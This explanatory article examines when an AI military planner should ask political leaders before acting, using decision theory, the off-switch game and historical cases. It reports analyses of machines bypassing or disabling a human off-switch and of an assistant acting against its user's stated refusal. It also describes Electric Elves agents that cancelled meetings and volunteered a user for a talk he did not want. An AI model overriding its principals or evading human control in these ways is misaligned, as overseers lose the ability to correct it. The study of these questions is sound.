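# When an AI war planner should ask political leaders and when it should act

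## What an AI war planner does and why it would need to ask

An AI war planner is an AI system that proposes military courses of action at the level of a campaign or a crisis, or has authority to start them. A course of action is a candidate plan that specifies which forces do what, where, when and to what end. The planner serves political leaders, the elected or appointed people who decide what a country wants from the use of force and what it would refuse to risk for it. Together, these decisions make up the leaders' aim. Leaders rarely state their aim in enough detail to settle every choice, so the right decision will often depend on something the planner does not know about them. It can then ask them, act on its best estimate, or hold off.

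Armed forces already use AI to produce and rank plans, but no system that the US military has publicly described has authority to start a campaign-level operation based on its own estimate of what leaders want.

### Military planning with AI in 2026

A staff plans an operation in four steps: it analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, analyses each by wargame or simulation, and chooses one (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*). Computers have helped with this since the 1970s, at first through decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since then towards systems that learn from data. Such software is generally called a decision-support system, and it can generate, evaluate and rank options for a commander.

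Planning systems have recently begun to produce more options in less time. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, two vendors' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). No commander reads 300 options, so the commander probably sees only the top of the ranking.

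The Army took COA-GPT, an experimental platform that generates and compares courses of action, to a large exercise in California in July 2026. The platform's developers hope to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, from the military news service DVIDS. US Space Command used AI tools on a real order at a planning summit in November 2025. Its teams received five campaign objectives, loaded doctrine and manuals into the tools, and checked the output. One of the command's analysts described the process as "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*).

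In software demonstrations by the contractor Palantir, an analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to an enemy unit, and the chatbot offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. The analyst can then send the options to a commander for approval, as NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* recounts.

US forces used related tools in the 2026 war with Iran. They hit more than 2,000 targets in the opening days, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026). A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told Manson that AI first screened incoming data and picked out points of interest for human analysts. Her unnamed sources said the command was using Anthropic's language model Claude within Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that draws on more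 than 150 data sources. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. She also cites an Air Force general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings to cockpits from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds.

Most of this is target processing, a narrower job than planning a campaign. The software finds targets and puts them in order for a war whose purposes people have already chosen.

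Agent Network is the programme closest to an AI war planner. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered it in a January memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It is meant to use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. According to the Department of War's June launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds.

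### What people still decide

Officials consistently say that humans decide what to strike. The Central Command spokesman told Manson that the tools do not make targeting decisions. In a video message quoted in TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Department of War states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

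That boundary is still under pressure. Army leaders want AI to allow "human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells the Department of War to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the general in charge of Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all of its agents' work. He added that his staff were deciding, daily and weekly, what to let the agents do on their own.

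*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes future agents that plan, test and execute complex actions, with the human moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This usually means that the human no longer approves each step but supervises a process that runs unless someone intervenes. Tadross and Jonker work for Scale AI, which sells such systems, so their description reflects a supplier's hopes for its market.

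A planner with authority to act is therefore still hypothetical, though plausible. Park and colleagues note that security restrictions make the maturity of automated planning systems hard to assess from outside, so they work from public doctrine.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control once AI takes a larger part in targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An official interviewed by Defense One expected that governing all of the department's AI agents would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

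The approvers in all these accounts are mostly military commanders. Political leaders are less directly involved. They choose whether to fight, how far to let a war spread and what losses to accept, and a campaign-level planner would face those choices.

### Facts, aims and permission

A planner could put three quite different kinds of question to leaders, and the phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur them.

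Questions about facts concern the state of the world, such as whether launchers are loaded or a building is still a barracks. Leaders are usually the wrong people to ask, because analysts and sensor data are better sources. But some facts are known only to leaders, such as a secret offer they made to the enemy government last night.

A question about aims concerns what leaders want, such as how much danger to a fleet they would accept to keep a war from spreading. Satellite images can't answer it. A planner can infer something from speeches, earlier decisions and written guidance, but the leaders are the authority on the answer.

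When a planner asks "May I strike?", it is asking for permission. It may need permission even when it is certain what leaders would prefer, because rules can reserve some decisions for leaders.

The differences matter because answering one kind of question can leave the others unanswered. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 175 people. Investigators believe that officers took the coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by TRT World. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as an active target. It is not yet clear whether AI played any part in the error. If the preliminary account is right, the error was factual, and the missile would have hit the school even if leaders had stated their aims perfectly and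 signed every authorisation.

A planner can also have permission to act without knowing what the leader wants to achieve. If a leader approves an airstrike from a list of options, the planner gains authority to carry it out but learns little about why the leader chose it. The leader may have wanted the threat gone whatever the consequences, or may have misjudged how the enemy would respond. A refusal is just as hard to interpret, because it might reflect an aim or a fact that the planner doesn't know. The official assurances about human control are nearly all about permission. The planner's harder problem is learning the leader's aims, and requiring a human to approve each strike does not by itself solve it.

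The manager of the COA-GPT programme told DVIDS that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major scientific hurdle, and his team lets officers sketch on a shared map to reduce miscommunication. Written objectives help, but a list of them does not determine what to do when two conflict. Any system that ranks options has to give each objective some weight, whether or not a person chose that weight.

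### The assistance game

The common way to design a goal-directed machine is to give it a fixed objective. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook Wood and colleagues quote, call this the standard model. In this model, AI is the construction of agents that do the right thing, and the objective that people provide defines what is right. A planner given the objective "protect the fleet" will search for the plan that protects the fleet best. It may have good reason to ask about facts, but it has no reason to ask about aims, because it is built to treat the objective it was given as the only one that counts.

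*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, sets out an alternative that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same world and share one payoff, which depends on θ (theta), a quantity that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The payoff at each moment is R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H is the human's action and a_M is the machine's. Both players try to maximize the expected total payoff over time.

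The machine starts with a belief about θ, which is a list of probabilities, one for each aim the human might have. It revises these probabilities as it gets evidence, which can be anything the human does, such as giving an order, hesitating or answering a question.

The machine does well only when it serves the human's actual aim, so it benefits from learning what that aim is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that good play in such a game can include active learning by the machine and deliberate teaching by the human. Asking leaders a question is a form of active learning. In this model, a planner that is already fairly sure of the aim, or short of time, may do better to act without asking.

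The 2016 model makes two simplifications that may not hold when the human is a government. It assumes that the human knows θ, but leaders sometimes discover what they want only when they face a choice. It also has a single human player, which leaves out disagreement within a cabinet.

### The fleet example

In a hypothetical case, enemy forces are readying coastal missiles near a fleet, and the planner can strike the missiles or hold fire. It has identified them correctly and has authority to do either, so its only uncertainty is what the leaders want most. They may care most about protecting the fleet or about keeping the conflict from widening. Based on what it has seen of them, the planner assigns a 70% probability to the first aim and 30% to the second.

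| | Leaders care most about protecting the fleet (70%) | Leaders care most about keeping the conflict from widening (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strike | +60 | −100 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Holding is scored zero because it is the baseline, not because it is harmless. Each figure for a strike measures how much better or worse the leaders would judge the strike than holding, given their aim. The units are arbitrary, so multiplying every figure by ten would not change the choice.

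To compare the two options the planner needs their expected values. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, with each one weighted by its probability. For a strike:

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−100) = 42 − 30 = +12

Holding has an expected value of 0. A planner that had to choose now, on this belief, would strike, even though it would see a 30% chance that striking was what its leaders most wanted to avoid.

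Nobody could measure these numbers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its study of military decision support that data about war are scarce, and that no system can remove the uncertainty from a question like "What will the enemy do?" The figure of −100 combines such a forecast with a judgement about how bad a wider war would be. Real leaders also have more than two possible aims. A planner that runs on a language model need not contain any such table, so the numbers describe a choice it faces rather than how it works inside.

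Writing these probabilities down is risky because people can mistake a figure like 70% for a finding. CSET lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the risks of these systems, and displaying a neat probability on a screen encourages it.

The numbers are still useful for seeing which considerations affect the decision, and in which direction. If p is the probability that leaders care most about the fleet, a strike has an expected value of 60p − 100(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 62.5%. The planner's 70% is slightly above that threshold. If the wider war were twice as bad, at −200, the threshold would rise to about 77%, and a planner that was 70% sure would hold. A staff officer could not defend −100 over −200 from data, but she could defend the claim that the more leaders dread a wider war, the surer a planner should be of their aim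 before it strikes.

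## What an answer from leaders is worth

At 70% confidence, the planner in the fleet example would strike, for an expected value of +12. Suppose it can first ask the leaders whether they care more about protecting the fleet or keeping the conflict from widening, and they answer correctly and at once. The answer is worth the average improvement it makes to the result of the planner's choice, which the planner can calculate before the leaders reply.

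### Choosing before and after the answer

The method comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out how a manager should decide whether to pay for a test before choosing. One of their examples is a clinic director who must decide whether to experiment further with a new drug before adopting it. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, gave the idea a compact form in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The value of information is a difference between two expected payoffs:

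value of information = expected payoff of the best action chosen after the answer − expected payoff of the best action chosen now

In symbols, where a is an action, U(a) its payoff and z an answer:

VOI = E_z[ max_a E[U(a) | z] ] − max_a E[U(a)]

In the first term, the planner picks the best action for each possible answer, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the second term, it must pick one action for all cases.

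In the fleet example, there is a 70% chance the leaders will say "the fleet", in which case the planner strikes, for a payoff of 60. There is a 30% chance they will say "keep it from widening", in which case the planner holds, for a payoff of 0.

Asking first: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42

Striking unasked, as before: 12

Value of the answer: 42 − 12 = 30

Raiffa and Schlaifer also show how to get the same figure by looking at what each answer would change. If the leaders say "the fleet", the planner does what it would have done anyway, so asking gains nothing. If they give the other answer, the planner holds back instead of striking and avoids a loss of 100. That happens 30% of the time, so asking is worth 30 on average. All of that value comes from the cases in which leaders would stop the strike.

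Thirty is also the most that weaker evidence, such as an evasive answer from the leaders or a hint from one of their speeches, could be worth to this planner. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the true value of an uncertain quantity, and he used the clairvoyant's worth as an upper limit on what anyone should pay for real evidence about it. The weaker evidence is also worth at least zero if getting it has no downside, because a planner that is free to choose after getting the evidence can always do what it would have done without it.

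Asking leaders a real question uses their time. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the expected cost of a test from the expected value of its result and call the difference the net gain. The subtraction makes sense only if both quantities are on one scale, and it is hard to put a minister's attention and the risk of a wider war on the same scale. If someone can, the planner should ask when the expected cost of asking is less than 30. In a crisis, much of that cost is delay, which is assumed to be zero here.

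### How the value depends on the planner's belief

As before, let p be the probability that leaders care most about the fleet. Asking first is worth 60p, because the planner then strikes only if leaders care most about the fleet. Without asking, striking is worth 60p − 100(1 − p) and holding is worth 0. The answer is therefore worth 100(1 − p) to a planner that would otherwise strike and 60p to one that would otherwise hold.

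| Belief that leaders put the fleet first | Best choice unasked | Expected payoff unasked | Expected payoff if it asks | Value of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Hold | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 50% | Hold | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 62.5% | Either | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 70% | Strike | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| 90% | Strike | 44 | 54 | 10 |
| 99% | Strike | 58.4 | 59.4 | 1 |

An answer is worth most when p is 62.5%, where striking and holding have equal expected value. Below that point, the planner would hold without an answer, so an answer helps by revealing that leaders want the strike, which becomes more likely as p rises. Above it, the planner would strike, so an answer helps by revealing that leaders don't want the strike, which becomes less likely as p rises.

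The value of an answer depends heavily on what the planner would do without one. If a wider war were twice as bad, at −200, a planner at 70% would hold rather than strike, and the answer would be worth 42 instead of 30. If the war were ten times worse than that, at −2,000, the answer would still be worth 42. A planner that is already holding runs no risk of starting the war, so all it can gain by asking is a strike its leaders would have wanted, and that gain is the same however bad the war would be.

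### Informative answers that are worth nothing

The value of an answer depends on more than how much it would teach the planner about its leaders. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communications, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At p = 50% the planner is one bit uncertain about the leaders' aim, and at 70% it is about 0.88 bits uncertain. Yet the table gives the answer the same value, 30, in both cases. The value is highest at 62.5%, although the planner is most uncertain at 50%.

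Two hypothetical questions make the gap clearer. Both are less direct than asking leaders what their aim is, and the planner starts at 70% each time.

The planner could ask, "Would you refuse to lose a single ship, whatever the consequences?" Suppose there is a one in seven chance that the leaders say yes, which would make the planner certain that they put the fleet first. Otherwise they give a vaguer answer, and its confidence that they do falls to 65%, still above the 62.5% threshold for striking. The question has exactly zero value because the planner strikes either way.

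The planner could instead ask, "Are you about to open talks with the enemy government?" Suppose a yes would lower its belief to 60%, a no would raise it to 80%, and the two replies are equally likely. It strikes after a no, for an expected value of 28, and holds after a yes, for a value of 0. The average is 14, so the question is worth 2.

On average, the question about ships removes about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the aim, and the question about talks removes about 0.035. The question about ships is worthless even though it is more than twice as informative. Its answer can make the planner certain of the aim, but only when that aim supports what the planner was going to do anyway.

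Howard argued in 1966 that attempts to use information theory outside communications had failed because it leaves out consequences. If losing all your money in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's measure assigns them the same amount of information.

His own example in Howard and Matheson's collection is a company bidding for a contract. The company is unsure of its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and of the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid has an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs would add only 1/96 to that, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it. Knowing the rival's bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, though its range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival's bid can bid just below it and win, or stay out if that price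 is too low. Knowing its own costs gives the company much less control over the result.

Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. A planner that values its questions one at a time can therefore underrate a set of them, and might drop two questions that together would have been worth the leaders' time.

### The off-switch game

So far the planner has asked leaders about their aim. It could instead ask for permission by proposing the strike and letting them allow or stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this arrangement as a small assistance game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, stand down, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

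| Machine's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Stand down | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

U is the action's value to the human, and as in any assistance game, only she knows it. In the fleet example, U is either +60 or −100.

The four researchers asked when a machine would have reason to leave its off-switch alone, since disabling the switch is one way to bypass the human. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing from being interrupted. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends this reasoning and treats a human override as a hindrance to an agent, whatever its goal. But the paper concedes that this conclusion can reverse if the agent is unsure of its objective, and calls the off-switch result the strongest available reply to its own argument.

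Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. Proposing and waiting is then never worse, in expectation, than the better of the other two moves. It is strictly better than both if the machine thinks the action could be good or bad.

The proof compares proposing an action with taking it at once and with standing down. Proposing leads to a different result from acting at once only when the human stops the action, which she does only when it would have done harm. It leads to a different result from standing down only when she allows the action, which she does only when it does no harm. Any difference therefore favours proposing. As long as the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, each comparison includes a case where proposing does better.

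The size of the advantage, which the paper writes as Δ, is the smaller of two numbers:

Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0, Pr(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0 }

For the fleet, Δ is the smaller of the advantage over standing down, 0.7 × 60 = 42, and the advantage over striking unasked, 0.3 × 100 = 30. So Δ is 30, the same as the value of the answer about aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has a non-negative expected value, and note that it holds even for a highly confident machine. At 99% confidence, letting the leaders decide would still be worth 1 more than striking unasked.

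Asking leaders is worthwhile because their choice is linked to U. If they approved strikes by tossing a coin, proposing a strike would be worth 6, compared with 12 for acting without approval, and the planner would do better to strike at once.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reproduces the result in a richer model, where the human sends a message about her preferences and the robot uses it to estimate her payoffs. A robot facing a fully rational human again never disables its switch. The model assumes that both sides know the robot's starting belief, which the paper considers unlikely in practice.

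The theorem's requirement that the human be rational is demanding. She has to know U, which depends on facts and forecasts as well as on what she wants. Leaders who know they fear a wider war can still misjudge the enemy and approve a strike that starts one. The theorem gives no assurance in such cases, though the paper has a second theorem for humans who sometimes choose wrongly.

### Permission is worth less than an aim

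Asking for permission and asking about aims both came out at 30 because the planner had only two options. Suppose it can also withdraw the fleet. Leaders who put the fleet first would value this at +40, since the ships would stay in range for some hours, and leaders who fear a wider war would value it at +20. Withdrawing without asking is now the planner's best choice, with an expected value of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34.

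If the planner asks about the leaders' aim, it will strike for the first kind of leader and withdraw for the second, which gives an expected value of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. The answer is worth 14, less than half its earlier value. A decent compromise makes asking less valuable because the planner loses less by guessing.

If the planner proposes the strike instead and does nothing if refused, its expected value is 0.7 × 60 = 42, only 8 more than if it withdraws without asking. The planner learns from a refusal what leaders don't want, but in the off-switch game it has no chance to use that information. A planner that could make a second proposal would recover the difference, but it would have to ask a second question.

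Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that people had to list the options by intuition before formal analysis could begin. A planner can therefore miscalculate the value of a question if the list is incomplete. If nobody thought of withdrawing the fleet, the planner would value the leaders' answer at 30.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit of their game, which is that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about its objective. With other sources, the machine might have an incentive to disable its off-switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide. A war planner would have many other sources, including speeches, cables, minutes and the record of earlier crises. The value of the leaders' answer to the planner depends on how much it would add to everything the planner could find out without them.

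### Neth's objections

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the theorem depends on implausibly strong assumptions about how machines use evidence. He grants for the sake of argument that AI systems follow decision rules, although he notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to one. He then gives two reasons why a machine that is unsure of human preferences might still not defer.

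An AI war planner might not value learning what leaders think. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation, but his proof covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case. Such a machine can have reason to avoid evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading. If it would hold fire without asking leaders, asking adds the risk that a misleading yes will lead it to strike.

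Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real machines will at best approximate it. Neth shows that a machine that gives any probability to updating wrongly will do better to refuse free information in some situations, but he doesn't show how often a planner would meet one.

This objection is much weaker if the leaders' decision takes effect automatically. If leaders judge correctly, proposing the strike yields 60 when they want it and 0 when they don't. Striking without asking yields 60 or −100, and holding yields 0 either way. Proposing is at least as good as either alternative whatever the leaders want, so even a planner that ranks options only by their worst outcome has no reason to avoid it. The planner also doesn't have to update its beliefs, because the leaders' answer determines whether the strike happens. In a footnote, Neth distinguishes a game in which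 the human's choice takes effect automatically from one in which the machine receives that choice and then makes its own. Doubts about how well the machine handles evidence apply to the second game.

His other reason, that the human's signal might not match her preferences, is harder to answer. Neth adapts an example of Stuart Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all equally likely, so its expected value is 40. There is a 90% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice's reply is always right, the expected value is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, slightly better than booking without asking.

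Suppose there is a small probability ε that her reply is the opposite of what she wants, because the line is bad or because she is lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. The expected value of deferring then falls to 40.5 − 41ε, which is below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Above that threshold, Rob does better to book without asking.

Rob still values information in this example. If the error rate is 2% and Alice says no, there is about a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't, so booking against her word has an expected value of almost 3. Rob would therefore listen to her and then book the room anyway. Deferring is worse for him than listening because it commits him to obeying her.

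The value of information can justify asking leaders a question but not, by itself, doing what they say. A war planner could apply the value-of-information formula correctly and still strike after leaders said no.

A defender of the off-switch game could reply that Rob is behaving sensibly, since nobody wants an assistant that obeys every garbled message. Neth agrees when Rob's starting belief is reasonable. But people turned to machines that are uncertain about their objective because the right objective was too hard to write down, and he expects the right starting belief about what humans want to be just as hard to write down.

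Another reply is that failures like this might be rare. The hotel example is designed so that asking raises the expected payoff by about 1%, and a slight doubt about Alice is enough to cancel that gain. In the original fleet example, asking raises the expected payoff from 12 to 42, so the leaders would have to be much less reliable to cancel the gain. Neth answers that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic and irreversible, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time.

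Neth is right that the theorem offers no guarantee once signals can mislead, but a planner that is 70% confident would still have a strong reason to ask. The strength of that reason depends on the planner's starting belief. If its designers had given it a starting belief that left it 99% confident about the same leaders, it would value their answer at 1 instead of 30, and a small doubt about whether they meant what they said would lead it to strike without asking them.

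## How a short decision window changes the choice

The calculations so far assume that leaders answer immediately. In a crisis they may be asleep, in a car or on another call, and the action may no longer be possible by the time anyone reaches them. An action's decision window is the time during which it is still possible and useful. A planner that asks a question has to estimate how likely an answer is to arrive before the window closes. It also needs a fallback action, which is what it will do if no answer arrives by then.

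### Adding time to the fleet example

Let q be the chance that an answer arrives before the window closes. We subtract 2 points for the leaders' attention and assume that any answer that arrives is right, which overstates how reliable leaders are when they are rushed.

Suppose first that the planner can still strike at the last moment. It is 70% sure that leaders put the fleet first, so it can ask, wait, and strike at the end if it hears nothing. An answer makes the outcome worth 42 on average, and silence leaves it at 12:

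42q + 12(1 − q) − 2 = 10 + 30q

Trying to reach leaders first is better than striking without asking whenever 30q exceeds 2, which means whenever q, the chance of reaching them, is above about 7%. The planner should therefore try even when it will probably fail to reach them.

Suppose the planner loses the chance to strike if no answer comes in time, perhaps because the enemy is about to move the launchers into tunnels. The planner then holds, which is worth 0. If q is the chance of an answer in time, asking is worth 42q − 2, which is more than the 12 from striking unasked only if q is above one third. For a planner that is 95% sure, striking unasked is worth 52 and asking is worth 57q − 2, so asking is better only if q is above about 0.95.

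| Belief that leaders put the fleet first | Value of an immediate answer | q needed if the planner can still strike at the end | q needed if waiting forfeits the strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30 | 7% | 7% |
| 70% | 30 | 7% | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 20% | 85% |
| 95% | 5 | 40% | 95% |
| 99% | 1 | Never worth asking | Never worth asking |

At 50%, the two thresholds are the same because the planner would hold fire anyway and loses nothing when the chance to strike passes. At 99%, an answer is worth less than the attention leaders would spend on it.

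What the planner can still do if no answer arrives matters as much as the length of the window. For example, a planner that is 95% sure and has an even chance of hearing back in time should ask if it can still strike when the window closes. If waiting would forfeit the strike, it should strike without asking, even though its confidence, its leaders and the time available are the same.

This model assumes that silence reveals nothing about what leaders want, which may be wrong. Suppose leaders who put the fleet first would reply in time 80% of the time, because the decision is easy for them, while leaders who fear a wider war would want to talk it over and would reply in time only 40% of the time. A planner that starts out 70% confident that leaders put the fleet first, and hears nothing, should lower that confidence to about 44%. That is below the 62.5% at which a strike breaks even, so its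 best fallback changes from striking to holding.

### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies the same choice in an office, where a software agent must judge when to hand a decision to a person and when to take it back. Most earlier systems chose once, either acting or handing over the decision and waiting. The paper instead proposes a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. The agent can ask, wait a set time, act, or accept some loss to postpone the deadline and ask again. In the paper's notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, after which the agent acts. D stands for postponing the deadline, so HDHA means ask, postpone, ask again, then act.

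The worth of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to reply at each moment, what delay costs and what it costs to buy time. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, asking for up to T minutes and then acting has an expected value of

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] [Q_A − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and F(T) is the probability of a reply by time T. Q_H is the value of the human's decision, Q_A is the value of the agent's, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. Setting Q_H to 42, Q_A to 12, F(T) to q and the waiting loss to zero gives 42q + 12(1 − q), which is the fleet calculation before subtracting the penalty for using the human's attention.

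If each minute of delay does the same harm and the chance of a reply in any given minute stays constant, a planner that was right to ask should keep waiting until the reply comes. Suppose each minute of delay loses 2 points and leaders take five minutes to reply on average. However long the planner has already waited, its expected loss from waiting further is 10 points and its expected gain from the answer is 30. If leaders took twenty minutes on average, the expected loss would be 40 points and the planner should never have asked. A time limit makes sense only if something changes during the wait, such as the window for action being about to close or growing doubt that the message got through.

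Electric Elves gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. An early version learned from its users' past choices when to ask them. Once it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat waiting in a meeting room. The developers added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted on its own. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time-out forced it to choose, and another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

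The fixed time-out failed because it ignored how bad the agent's own decision might be. Its replacement planned ahead, using estimates of the possible harms and of how quickly each user replied. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model scored acting at once at 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely at −277, and asking with a time limit at 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking with a time limit scored no better than acting at once, and adding a step to gain more time roughly halved the score.

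Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it compares two versions in one group that included the developers, and the worst outcome was a cancelled meeting. Daily use also let the developers learn how long people took to reply and how much harm a mistake did. A war planner would have few crises to learn from, and its leaders would probably answer differently in each.

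### How long real windows are

In their 1980 report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that an intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target and that submarine missiles could arrive sooner. In a 1981 newspaper report, *U.S. early warning system ‘a $15 billion bungle’* (Papers Past), officials said that Soviet submarine missiles could hit their targets within 10 minutes.

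Detecting a missile attack takes up some of the time available to respond to it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. One 1960s system gave three to seven minutes of warning for missiles launched from submarines off the North American coast. The collection also quotes Robert Gates, a White House aide in the 1970s who later became defence secretary, as saying that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

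These are Cold War figures. Flight times depend on distance and trajectory, so they should still be roughly right for the same kinds of missile. Decision times also depend on procedures, which may have changed.

Suppose, in the timing model, that leaders take ten minutes to reply on average, with the same chance of replying in each minute until they do. The chance of an answer is about 39% in a five-minute window and about 95% in a thirty-minute one. If the strike is lost when no answer comes in time, a planner that is 70% sure should ask in either window. A planner that is 95% sure should strike without asking in the five-minute window and ask in the thirty-minute one, though only by a small margin.

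### An answer that came too late

On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over United Airlines Flight 93 at about 9:28 a.m. and turned it towards Washington. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, reconstructed what followed. Word of the hijacking reached the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control, by 9:34. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and were told that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the FAA's command centre raised the question of fighters with headquarters again, and was told that everybody had just left the room.

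The passengers on United Flight 93 fought back against the hijackers, and the aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 on 11 September 2001. The air defence sector responsible for the area first heard of the hijacking at 10:07. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney that the aircraft was 80 miles out and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney gave it almost immediately, in a time his chief of staff compared to a batter deciding whether to swing.

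The authorisation reached the air defence sector at 10:31. Officers there did not pass it to the fighter pilots over Washington, because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. Cheney believed the pilots had received it, and at 10:39 he told the defence secretary that they had already brought down a couple of aircraft.

Almost none of the delay was the leader's thinking time. The question took more than half an hour to get from the FAA to Cheney, by which time it was out of date, and his answer took at least 16 minutes to reach the sector. So q has to be the chance that somebody recognises the question, it reaches a leader, the leader answers, and the people or machines who will act receive and understand the answer, all in time. If each of those four steps had an independent 80% chance of happening in time, q would be only 41%.

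The 9/11 Commission also estimated that, without the passengers' revolt, the aircraft would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. The military would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find it, get authority, tell the pilots and intercept it. The Commission doubted that this would have been enough time, and thought commanders were unlikely to have ordered a shoot-down on their own.

Their fallback action was to hold. At about 10:10 the sector had told its pilots that they had no clearance to shoot. But a separate group of fighters began taking off from Andrews Air Force Base at 10:38, after the Secret Service asked for help outside the military chain of command. Pilots who launched from 10:42 onward flew "weapons free", meaning the lead pilot could decide whether to shoot. For part of that morning, two sets of fighters over the same city had opposite fallback actions. The president and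 vice president told the inquiry they had not known that the Andrews fighters were in the air.

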